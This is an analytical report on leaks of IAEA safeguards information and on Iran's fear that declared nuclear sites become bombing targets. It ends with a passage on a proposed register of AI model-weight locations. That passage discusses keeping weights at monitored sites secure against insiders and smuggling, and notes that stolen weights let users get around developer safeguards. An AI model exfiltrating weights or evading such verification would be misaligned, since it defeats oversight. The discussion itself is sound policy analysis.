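Newer cryptography may reduce this problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes tracking warheads with sealed records and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A state could, for example, prove that its sealed entries add up to less than a treaty limit. Perry and Zhukov present this as a way to avoid intrusive physical inspections, but the proof covers only the records. If a state enters false figures that add up correctly, the proof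 still works, and someone would have to inspect the warheads to detect this.

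## Cases in which safeguards information got out

Limits on who reads or copies a declaration reduce the chance of a leak but have not always prevented one. In 1981 an IAEA inspector took his doubts about safeguards in Iraq to the US Senate. The United States published its own draft declaration by mistake in 2009. In 2012 intruders published data from an old IAEA server, although the agency did not believe they had taken safeguards information. In 2025 the agency accused Iran of having collected confidential IAEA documents.

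### The American declaration of 2009

On 7 May 2009 the Government Printing Office, which prints documents for Congress, put a 266-page description of American civilian nuclear sites and activities on its website. It was a draft of the first declaration the United States had prepared under its Additional Protocol. The fullest account is *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

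American law barred classified information from the declaration, but the draft contained 14 diagrams of buildings or facilities. One showed part of a building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee where the government stored highly enriched uranium, and the draft gave the building and vault numbers. Another showed a plutonium store at the Savannah River site. Eleven more covered commercial reactors and fuel plants. Officials at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, said the information on these plants did not give the quantities and types of nuclear material, though it included commercially sensitive production figures.

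The document reached the website through a series of offices, most of which took some care with it.

| Date in 2009 | Office | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Department of Energy and NRC | Marked their contributions "Official Use Only" and sent them to the Department of Commerce |
| 17 April | Department of Commerce | Sent the combined draft to the State Department, with a letter calling it Official Use Only |
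| 30 April | State Department | Asked the National Security Council to treat it as "Sensitive but Unclassified" |
| Early May | National Security Council and White House clerks | Sent it to Congress without clear handling instructions |
| 5 May | House Parliamentarian | Read the president's one-page message but not the declaration, and ordered it printed |
| 5 and 6 May | A House clerk | Locked it in a safe, asked four offices for advice, then sent it for printing |
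| 7 May | Government Printing Office | Posted it online |

The draft lost its American marking when Commerce combined the contributions. Software supplied by the IAEA printed "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" on the pages, which is the IAEA's highest classification but has no legal force in the United States. Commerce officials said they could not add an American marking in the software, so they would have had to print every page, stamp it and scan it again. The agencies also wanted Congress to see exactly what the IAEA would receive, and they assumed that nobody would publish it.

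The only American label for the whole document was in the accompanying papers, and it confused people who did not normally use it. Several officials in Congress saw the word "unclassified" and concluded that they could publish the document. According to a presidential memorandum that month, the government used more than 107 different markings for sensitive but unclassified information.

The House clerk came closest to preventing the mistake. One of the people she asked, an IAEA official in New York, told her that each member state could decide whether to publish its declaration. The official was right but did not tell her what the American government had decided. A colleague said she could print the document because it was unclassified. She also believed the White House clerks had approved printing, but they later denied this.

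The printing office's inspector general found no wrongdoing by its staff. They had proofread the president's message but only scanned the declaration to check its page numbers and format (Ogden 2009, *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites*). The IAEA's marking was on nearly every page, and nobody questioned it. The office could receive 100 to 200 requests a day from the House and relied on its customers to identify sensitive documents. Ogden recommended written procedures and training, but acknowledged they might not have prevented the release because the clerk had already checked.

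Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, found the document and republished it on 1 June. The next day, a Commerce employee demanded that the printing office take the document down. The office replied that only the House could order this, and the House clerk soon did. The office also recalled the printed copies and had about 670 of more than 900 in a safe by December. It could not recall downloaded copies, and GAO still found the document on several websites in October.

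### Whether the 2009 release did any harm

Energy Secretary Steven Chu told a House hearing that the disclosure about uranium storage at Y-12 was "of great concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accidentally posts sensitive list of its nuclear sites*. He later told reporters that the information was already public, but that the list "gathers it up" in one document. Officials from the agencies that compiled the draft also told GAO that it was sensitive because it brought the information together. The vault numbers and building plan, however, might have deserved protection even on their own.

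GAO reported that, in the opinion of officials at Energy, Commerce and the NRC, the release did not appear to have damaged national security. None of the three agencies had formally assessed the damage. The officials thought an assessment unnecessary because they had checked the draft several times before sending it to Congress. But for at least some of those checks, managers at the national laboratories had certified that they had assessed the effect of giving the information to the IAEA, not of putting it on a public website, where far more people could read it.

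The sites' responses to the release are better evidence. The Department of Energy asked its laboratories to review their security, and none of its sites increased it. The NRC made sure that all the licensees in the document knew about the disclosure. Only the operators of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida expressed concern, because of its spent fuel pool, and they decided that their existing security was sufficient. These reviews suggest that the sites' security did not depend on the information staying secret, although each site was largely judging its own defences.

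Aftergood went further in FAS's *GAO*, a commentary on the investigation. He argued that if the release had no harmful effects, the document was not sensitive in any meaningful sense, and GAO should have questioned the label instead of recommending tighter controls. He also pointed out that no law prohibited publication. The declaration's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act meant only that the government did not have to release it on request. The IAEA had told FAS that it did not object.

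A vault plan could still be useful to a thief even after six months without known harm. Aftergood has a better case for most of the other pages, which listed research programmes and the addresses of well-known power stations. The government could have withheld the diagrams and vault numbers and published much of the rest. Even the details about Y-12 were likely to lose some of their value, since the plant's uranium was due to move to a new high-security warehouse in 2010.

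Some officials' concerns had little to do with theft. According to GAO, Energy and State Department officials feared that other countries would look for gaps in the declaration and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more closely, leaving it less time for countries such as Iran and Syria. Aftergood reported that an ambassador-level official feared other governments would see how cursory American reporting was and reduce their own cooperation. If the reporting was cursory, secrecy would have done more to protect the government's reputation than to prevent theft.

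The State Department now explicitly tells Congress not to print the declaration or post it online, and the declaration's pages carry an American marking alongside the IAEA's. The printing office changed its order forms and trained staff to handle sensitive documents. The NRC told the Senate that it agreed with GAO's recommendations (NRC 2010), but the four agencies never completed the formal agreement on marking and handling that GAO wanted. The State Department said the agencies had coordinated on these issues anyway.

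### An inspector's testimony about Iraq

Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building in Iraq, on 7 June 1981. Roger Richter, an American inspector at the IAEA, resigned on 16 June and testified to the US Senate three days later. He said he believed that Iraq was seeking the ability to make nuclear weapons and that existing safeguards would not detect it. The transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981).

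Richter worked in the section responsible for Iraq. He told the senators what design information Iraq had supplied, how inspectors checked the fuel and how often they went. He probably learned about the reactor from the agency's files and his colleagues rather than from visits, because Iraq had admitted only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976.

A year before testifying, Richter wrote to the American mission to the IAEA about his concerns. JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms* reports that the State Department admitted receiving this report but would say only that officials had read it. About a week before his testimony, Richter telephoned Senator Alan Cranston from Vienna. Cranston presented IAEA documents to the committee the day before Richter appeared, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents*. Because an inspector's duty of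 confidentiality covers disclosures to his own government, Richter may have breached it well before he spoke in public.

At the hearing, Richter wanted to read a passage from his report to the mission. Senator John Glenn asked whether it was classified, and a State Department representative said it was secret. Cranston replied that two people from the department disagreed about this, and that the press already had the passage. The chairman read out the confidentiality clause of the IAEA Statute and asked Richter not to read the passage, so Richter paraphrased it.

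Cranston argued that the public needed to know whether the inspections worked, and that the agency marked nearly everything confidential. Glenn welcomed Richter's testimony but warned that officials could not release secrets whenever they felt morally obliged to. His objection is serious, because an employee who sees only part of a case may misjudge what is safe to reveal. But Richter had already raised his concerns privately, with little visible result, and he declined to give the committee his full report. Governments that relied on the inspections also had good reason to want to know the inspections' weaknesses.

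Richter's testimony damaged confidence in the IAEA, but there is no sign that it helped anyone steal nuclear material. It came after the Israeli raid, so it cannot have prompted the attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *No more safeguards?* called the testimony the "final blow" after the raid and a dismissive remark by President Reagan about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?* reported that Director General Sigvard Eklund disagreed with Richter and said inspectors or French technicians would very probably have detected secret activity.

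An appendix to the hearing also disputed parts of the testimony. It is headed "IAEA comments", but its wording suggests that an American government body wrote it. Richter had said that the agreement with Iraq limited inspectors to three visits a year. According to the appendix, the agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of two reactors, with further inspections if necessary, and the IAEA was planning additional measures for when Osirak began operating. This corrected him on the agency's legal rights but could not show how well inspections of a working reactor would have gone.

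The agency also published some information itself. After inspectors returned to Iraq in November 1981, the IAEA's bulletin reported that they had found 39 French fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that this matched earlier inspections. The item appeared alongside an article by Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards. The IAEA normally keeps such figures confidential, but Iraq may not have minded, because this one supported its claim that all its enriched uranium was accounted for. A leak can thus pressure the agency to disclose more to answer its critics.

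The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Richter's testimony after the hearing as *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*. He had asked for wider inspection rights, but the main expansion came only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's undeclared weapons programme in the early 1990s. That discovery supported his general concern about undeclared activities but did not prove him right about Osirak. There is no clear sign that his testimony changed the agency's confidentiality rules.

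### Iran and the agency's documents

In 2025 the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed "highly confidential documents belonging to the Agency". It said this raised serious concerns about Iran's cooperation and could undermine the agency's work in Iran. The statement appeared in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi's report of 31 May. The Board of Governors had asked him in November 2024 for a full assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. The report was itself confidential, but Reuters saw it, and NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quoted the passage.

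Grossi called the acquisition "bad" on 9 June and said it dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Iran had already responded to the Board report in a note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The accusation deserves to be taken seriously because the Director General made it formally to the governments that oversee him. But it is the agency that calls the evidence "conclusive", and outsiders cannot judge the evidence from the quoted passage. The passage also does not identify the documents or how Iran obtained them. The source could have been a staff member, another government or an intruder.

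The documents probably included more than copies of Iran's declarations, which Iran would already have had. They could have been the agency's analyses, correspondence or plans, in which case the agency was trying to protect its own information from a state it was inspecting.

The main danger in such a case is weaker inspection. A state that knows what the inspectors suspect, and why, can prepare for their questions. The inspectors may then have to reconsider answers they had accepted, without knowing which ones the state prepared using the inspectors' files. If the documents revealed that another government had supplied information, that government might share less in future. However, the quoted passage does not give an example of an inspection that the loss harmed.

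The visible response was diplomatic. The agency reported the matter to the Board as a problem with Iran's cooperation, and the public learned of it from press reports about a confidential Board document.

### Data from an old server

On 25 November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. An IAEA spokeswoman said the data came from "an old server that was shut down some time ago", according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The group wanted the experts to sign a petition asking the IAEA to investigate Israel's nuclear site at Dimona.

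Accounts of how the group got the data differ slightly. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information* reported that Director General Yukiya Amano described a theft by hackers several months earlier. *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, said the group had somehow acquired an old server that still had data on it. On either account, switching off a computer did not protect data already copied from it or left on it.

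Amano was "confident" that Parastoo had not stolen safeguards information, but admitted that the agency did not know everything about the incident. Jeffrey Lewis, a non-proliferation specialist, said the experts on the list had nothing to do with safeguards. The group later claimed to have confidential information and access to a newer server, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. A group seeking publicity has reason to exaggerate, and an agency trying to reassure its members has reason to play down a breach. The published list is evidence only that the group obtained contact details.

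The people on the list suffered the clearest harm. The group threatened them with vague consequences if they did not sign the petition. It also said it would publish more personal information if the killing of Iranians linked to their country's nuclear programme continued, according to RFE/RL. Even a contact list that reveals nothing about uranium can expose the people on it to intimidation. The agency said it was taking "all possible steps" to protect its systems and data.

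### Where the leaks began and what harm they did

| Case | Where the leak began | Who received the information | Main harm or risk | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American declaration, 2009 | The state itself | The public | Embarrassment, and a possible security risk at a few sites | Clearer markings and printing procedures |
| Richter's testimony, 1981 | An IAEA inspector | His government, then the public | Less confidence in inspections | No clear change to confidentiality rules |
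| IAEA documents obtained by Iran, reported in 2025 | Not publicly known | The state under inspection | Possibly weaker inspections | A formal complaint to the Board |
| Old IAEA server, 2012 | An outside group | The public | Threats to the experts named | A promise to protect the agency's systems |

The American leak occurred when an American office published its own country's copy of the draft declaration. Neither better security at the IAEA nor the on-premises and sealed-record methods discussed earlier would have prevented it. The United States sent its final declaration to the agency on 3 July 2009, almost two months after the draft appeared online. The agency's defences protect only the copies it holds, and a state makes several others while preparing a declaration.

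Those methods would work better against a leak from inside the agency. But Richter caused political damage mainly by explaining how inspections worked and what he thought of them. He could have done much of that from memory, and the agency could not dismiss him because he had already resigned.

None of the four cases led to a known theft of nuclear material. This is weak evidence that leaks are harmless. Suppose that one leak in ten led to a theft. The chance that four randomly chosen leaks would include no thefts is

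$$(1-0.1)^4 \approx 0.66$$

or about 66 per cent. Even a much higher risk than governments would accept could easily produce the same record.

Publicly known leaks are a biased sample, because the public hears about a leak only when someone publishes the information, testifies, boasts or makes an accusation. A careful thief or intelligence service would do none of these things. The known cases therefore probably include too many leaks that caused political embarrassment and too few that quietly helped an adversary. Other leaks may have stayed unknown because they did no harm, so the known cases cannot show how dangerous the average leak is.

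The time before discovery also matters. American officials learned of their mistake less than four weeks after publication, and every site on the list could then review its security. Iran had obtained the IAEA's documents years before the agency told the Board in 2025. If someone secretly copied the inventory of a uranium store, its guards would have no particular reason to move the material or change their routine.

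## Iran and the fear that declared locations become bombing targets

Iran's complaints to the IAEA are mostly about the risk of bombing rather than theft. Since at least 2005, it has warned that a hostile state could attack its nuclear facilities and has said the agency should guard its information accordingly. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors have not seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium since.

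Fences and guards are of little use against aircraft. A bomber can do a great deal of damage knowing only the site, whereas a thief has to know which room holds the uranium. The IAEA's draft security guidance rates a site's general position as "not sensitive", and large buildings are visible from space anyway. For a plant deep underground, an attacker would learn more from the design information questionnaire, which describes the facility's layout.

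### The letters of 2005 and 2021

The IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran's long defence of its nuclear programme, contains an early statement of this fear. Iran asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities" by Israel and by opposition groups. It complained that Western media always received the Director General's confidential reports before the Board of Governors met. It said the latest example, a report on plutonium research, had reached the press before a senior official presented it to the Board in June 2005. Iran also accused the agency of releasing confidential information about military sites, but did not say what the information was or how it had become public.

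In the letter, Iran also defended its late notice of the enrichment plant at Natanz. It argued that it had broken no rule, because it had agreed to the modified Code 3.1 only in 2003. Until then, the original deadline applied, which was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A government that fears an air raid has reason to prefer this later deadline, since it gives outsiders less time with an official description of an unfinished plant. Other governments may dislike it because they could learn of an enrichment plant only six months before it can start.

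In 2005, Iran did not treat the general location of its main facilities as secret. The letter places a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA circulated the letter at Iran's request.

In a February 2021 letter, Gharib Abadi repeated the warning about armed attack and said Iran's concerns had grown. He objected to how much detail the Director General's reports gave, including gram quantities of nuclear material and information on how Iran built and ran its facilities. Diplomats heard similar details at technical briefings. He also complained that the UN Security Council, which received the reports on the 2015 nuclear deal, released them before the Board had decided to make them public.

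According to the IAEA's copy of Gharib Abadi's letter, the 1,000 or more users of the GovAtom website came from every member state. Israel is a member, so on his account the agency was giving the reports to a government from which Iran expected an attack, even without a leak. He asked the agency to send the reports only to members of the Board. That could have excluded Israel, but not the United States, which has a seat on the Board.

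### From declaration to bombing in one day

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure, during years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for 13 June because Israel began bombing that day, as Reuters reported in the Cyprus Mail. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

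Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Director General Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material, according to the IAEA. Grossi told the Board later that month that he had replied the same day, saying that Iran must declare any nuclear material it moved out of a safeguarded facility and that he was ready to work with Iran on this.

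The reporting rules would have given Iran some time. An inventory change report is due 30 days after the end of the month, so Iran could have moved uranium on 13 June and told the agency by 30 July, five weeks after the bombing stopped. But this would have worked only if the uranium went to a store the agency already knew about. A new store for more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility, so Iran would have had to describe it to the agency before using it, which would be hard to do while looking for a hiding place during an air raid.

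The agency received no accounting reports from Iran after the attacks began, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It withdrew its inspectors, and an Iranian law of 2 July suspended cooperation. Grossi had earlier written to Araghchi, when the fighting ended, to propose a meeting, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025).

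### The uranium nobody has checked

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained

$$440.9 \times 0.60 \approx 264.5\ \text{kg of uranium-235}$$

The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a first nuclear explosive. The stock contains about ten and a half times that amount, which is why the agency warned that it could be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

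Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months. They were still visiting the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but its Russian fuel is enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

Iran has said that the attacks destroyed the stockpile or buried it under rubble. Grossi believes that most of it survived, according to Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025). Neither claim can be checked from outside, but they are partly compatible, because uranium buried in a blocked tunnel could still be intact.

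In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month, through a process Britain, France and Germany had started in August, and Iran declared the agreement void. Iran formally ended it after the Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information and access. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

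### Naming the tunnels

In a report of 27 February 2026, the agency told member states for the first time where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20 and 60 per cent, naming a tunnel complex at Isfahan. It mentioned the complex while describing satellite images of regular vehicle traffic near the entrance, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. Diplomats had already told reporters that much of the most highly enriched uranium was there.

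The IAEA marked the report "For official use only" and sent it to the Board and the Security Council. The United States and Israel launched new attacks on Iran the next day. The Los Angeles Times lists Revolutionary Guard command sites, air defences, missile and drone launch sites and military airfields among the targets. AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) that nuclear facilities were also hit during the war.

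In March, Grossi went to Washington for a conference and meetings with the American government. While there, he said that the new Isfahan plant was underground and that the agency had not visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments on the location of its nuclear material and facilities "deeply troubling" and warned that unauthorised disclosure could breach the agency's obligations (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*).

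On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. On 13 November the agency told member states that it still did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts remained unknown. This is consistent with Grossi's remark in March, since he could have known that the plant was underground at Isfahan without knowing which tunnel it was in.

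### Why Iran says it cannot give the location

Iran's best argument is that the United States, one of the governments that bombed it, can learn where the surviving uranium is without a leak. If Iran tells the agency the location, the agency will report to the Board, and the United States will read the report as a Board member. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 permits this when the Board needs the information, so the confidentiality rules protect Iran only from those outside the Board and the agency.

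Inspections of the damaged sites could also help an attacker. Araghchi said in November 2025 that it was "clearly not wise" to let the agency report to the attackers on where they had struck and how much damage they had done (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says no access to bombed nuclear sites without IAEA deal*). Air forces normally want to know whether a raid worked before deciding whether to repeat it. An inspector who found one store destroyed and another intact would give them that information, even if he was only trying to account for the uranium.

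The danger was real, as a second campaign followed the first within nine months. In November 2026 Iran accused the American president of making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" against its nuclear facilities. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the agency about the offer and asked it to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited the agency's information. A reward that large could tempt agency staff, although there is no report that anyone has accepted it.

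Iran also believes the agency has given it nothing in return for its openness. After the June attacks, the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of "inaction" and demanded that he condemn the attacks. Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards obligations when legal and practical conditions allow. In September 2026, its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said it would cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit".

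### Why the agency says it must have it

The Board cannot judge whether Iran is complying unless it knows what material the agency has not checked and why. This judgment is legal as well as political, because paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. By September 2026 the agency had told the Board that it could not verify this for Iran, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

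Some details are hard to leave out of a report. Vehicles at a tunnel entrance mean little unless the reader knows that the tunnel held uranium close to weapons grade. The agency could have reported traffic near "a storage location", but the governors would have wanted to know which one, and those whose countries have good satellites could have identified it.

Grossi has also told Iran that it cannot suspend the agreement "under any circumstances", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). Other governments have good reason to support him, because many states have enemies and could stop reporting during a crisis if fear of attack ended the duty to declare. Inspections also matter more after an attack, since it may persuade a state that it needs a nuclear weapon.

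The agency accepts that the bombing created an unprecedented situation and has suggested "technical and gradual measures". The safeguards agreement leaves some room for these. Its provision for unusual circumstances, paragraph 76(d), would cover a tunnel too dangerous to enter, but not a refusal to state what is in it. Iran could provide that information by letter, without letting anyone near the site.

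Iran could also use its right to show inspectors the new plant's plans on its own premises. But this would not hide the location, because inspectors would still have to visit the plant to check the drawings.

### What Iran's own agreement allows

Gharib Abadi argues in his letter that the Director General's reports should contain only "summarized information". But under paragraph 5, that limit applies to publication, and the Board can receive specific facts when it needs them.

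| What the agency disclosed or could disclose | Audience | How it fares under Iran's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| List of facilities that contain nuclear material | Public | Iran's subsidiary arrangements allow it |
| Weight and enrichment of the stock | Board | Acceptable, because the Board has to know what is unaccounted for |
| Storage of the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels | Board | Probably acceptable, but the agency has to justify the detail |
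| The new plant's position underground | Audience in Washington | Hard to fit into any exception |

By Iran's account, its arrangements let the agency publish the list of facilities and the amounts of material in effective kilograms. The stock of 60 per cent uranium would come to

$$440.9 \times 0.60^2 \approx 159\ \text{effective kilograms}$$

The public could therefore learn that Iran had nuclear material at Natanz and Isfahan, and roughly how important the total was. Iran can hardly argue that naming these sites is a breach. But the list does not link the 60 per cent uranium to a particular tunnel complex, so the February report was more specific than anything the arrangements allow the agency to publish.

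The agency sent that report to the Board without publishing it, so whether the detail was lawful depends on whether the Board needed it, not on the limit on publication. The agency has the better argument here, given the traffic at the entrance and eight months without access. Sending the report to the Security Council is less clearly lawful, because paragraph 5 mentions only the Board and staff. But the IAEA Statute requires the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's responsibilities, and the spread of nuclear weapons is plainly one of them.

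Iran has a stronger complaint about Grossi's remarks in Washington. Paragraph 5's ban on publication has no exception for facts already in the newspapers. If Grossi knew from Iran's declaration that the plant was underground, he should not have said so in public without permission. He may instead have been repeating what diplomats were saying, in which case he revealed no secret but still appeared to confirm their account. American planners probably learned nothing new from the remark, but it was a poor choice by the head of an agency that was asking Iran to trust it with the plant's exact location.

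Iran is also right that the agency's confidential reports reach the press. Reuters obtained the reports of February, June and November 2026 on the days the agency sent them out. All three are marked "For official use only", including the June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Nobody has publicly established who passed them on. Many people in many governments receive the reports, so the leaks may have come from outside the agency.

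### Whether the agency's information helped the attackers

Iranian officials have said that the Board's finding of 12 June gave Israel "political cover". This accusation concerns the excuse for the attack, not how Israel found its targets. It is understandable because the bombing began the next day. But Israel and the United States could hardly have prepared a campaign of that size in a day, so the finding is unlikely to have caused the attack, though it may have made it easier to defend in public.

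Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, put the broader question to Tariq Rauf, a former head of the agency's office for verification and security policy. Rauf said that observers connect the attacks of June 2025 and early 2026 with the agency's reports because the attacks came soon after the reports, but that it was "not at all accurate" to treat the reports as the basis for military action. His opinion carries some weight because he knows how the agency works and also criticises Western governments' influence on it. But he offered no evidence about what the attackers had read.

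In the complaints described here, Iran does not name a target that its enemies could have found only through safeguards information. The closest case is the new Isfahan plant, which Iran declared one day before the bombing. The attackers struck the tunnels where diplomats think the plant is, but the agency did not have the plant's exact location and so cannot have passed it on. The attackers also had other reasons to strike the tunnels and may not have been aiming at the new plant.

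They also had other sources. American, British and French leaders announced in September 2009 that their intelligence services had for years followed the construction of a secret Iranian enrichment plant, now called Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier. In 2018 Israel said that its agents had taken a large archive of nuclear documents out of Tehran. Rauf says that governments have given the agency intelligence about other countries' programmes, so information flows into the agency as well as out. Satellites can show roads, tunnel entrances and new construction without help from inspectors.

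Iran's argument about targeting leaves out that inspections can also clear a site that outside sources have wrongly identified as nuclear. In 2003 an Iranian opposition group named a military complex at Kolahdouz as a nuclear site, but inspectors who went there found no sign of work with nuclear material. Their visit gave other governments a reason to doubt the claim.

None of this proves that the attackers never used safeguards information. The agency had design information on Natanz and Fordow for years before the war, and parts of it would have been useful to a military planner. If Iran obtained confidential agency documents, as the agency says, a better-funded intelligence service could presumably have done the same, and its government would have had good reason to keep that secret. The American reward offer suggests that the United States wants information it does not have now, but this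 is weak evidence about what it had before the war, because the agency itself has received little new information since June 2025.

Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites after June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked the country again in February 2026. This secrecy did not prevent the second war, though it may have protected some of the uranium during it. It also worked against Iran, because a government inclined to attack can assume the worst about uranium that nobody can check. Reuters noted the day before the new strikes that Washington could use the IAEA's report to argue that Iran was not being open.

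### Resolutions against attacks on safeguarded sites

Governments have condemned attacks on nuclear facilities several times, mostly in response to an attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487 and called it a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards system. The IAEA General Conference's resolution 444 of 1985 declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Its resolution 533 of 1990 added that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately.

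The 1990 resolution did not deter attacks for long. Within months, during the Gulf War, the United States bombed safeguarded research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The General Conference can express its members' opinion but cannot forbid them to use force, and the United States can veto any Security Council measure against itself or Israel.

The reference to "peaceful" facilities also lets an attacker argue that the facility it bombed was part of a weapons programme, and a finding of non-compliance makes this easier to claim. This is the serious part of Iran's complaint about political cover. But a finding of non-compliance does not mean the Board has found that the state is building a weapon, and neither finding gives another state a right to bomb it. The Board would also not be doing its job if it hid unexplained uranium traces because somebody might misuse the result.

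In September 2025, Iran and several other countries proposed a new General Conference resolution against attacks on safeguarded facilities, but Iran postponed it before it came to a vote.

### What India and Pakistan tell each other

In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. The same agreement requires each to give the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations every 1 January. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores with significant amounts of radioactive material.

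India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear sites in 1992. They did so again on 1 January 2002, when both had massed troops along the border after an attack on India's parliament. Giving an enemy the coordinates of a nuclear plant is therefore not always reckless, even when war looks possible.

The lists reveal much less than an IAEA declaration. They give locations, but not how much uranium is at each site or how the buildings are laid out. The two governments do not publish the lists, and no one inspects the sites to check them. A government could leave out a secret plant, but the other side might then bomb it and claim not to have known what it was, so each country has some reason to list a site to protect it. By contrast, a state that declares a site to the IAEA gets no promise from other governments not to attack it.

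It is hard to tell how much the agreement itself has done to prevent attacks. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation may have protected their plants more than the lists did. Each country also promises the other the same protection. Israel, by contrast, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not open its nuclear site at Dimona to IAEA safeguards, so Iran would be giving information to an enemy that has offered nothing similar.

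The greater obstacle is that Israel and the United States still want to stop Iran from enriching uranium to high levels, and by promising not to attack its plants they would give up a means they have already used twice. India, by contrast, has no realistic prospect of ending Pakistan's nuclear programme by force, so it loses little by promising not to try. Israel and the United States might more readily promise not to attack sites that inspectors can visit, for as long as the inspectors have access. Iran would then have a reason to declare the plant at Isfahan, but it would have to reveal the location before finding out whether they would keep the promise.

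## What a register of AI model-weight locations would contain and what its loss would cost

No international agency holds a register of where developers keep the weights of their AI models, and no existing agency could demand one. On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards for the most advanced models and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States and China were not in the group. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but it was still a proposal.

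Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that they can also get around the safeguards a developer applies when customers reach the model only through its servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who breaks in and copies the weights gets the model without spending that money.

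### What the proposals would collect

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how one country could check that another runs its AI models only under agreed rules. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model, because overseeing one copy achieves little if another runs elsewhere without oversight. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights at a small number of secured, monitored locations. The security would have to withstand insiders, including a developer trying to smuggle out a copy of its own model. An agency relying on this approach would need to know the locations.

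Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking the large-scale computing that a state declares and checking that it has no more. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the job alone:

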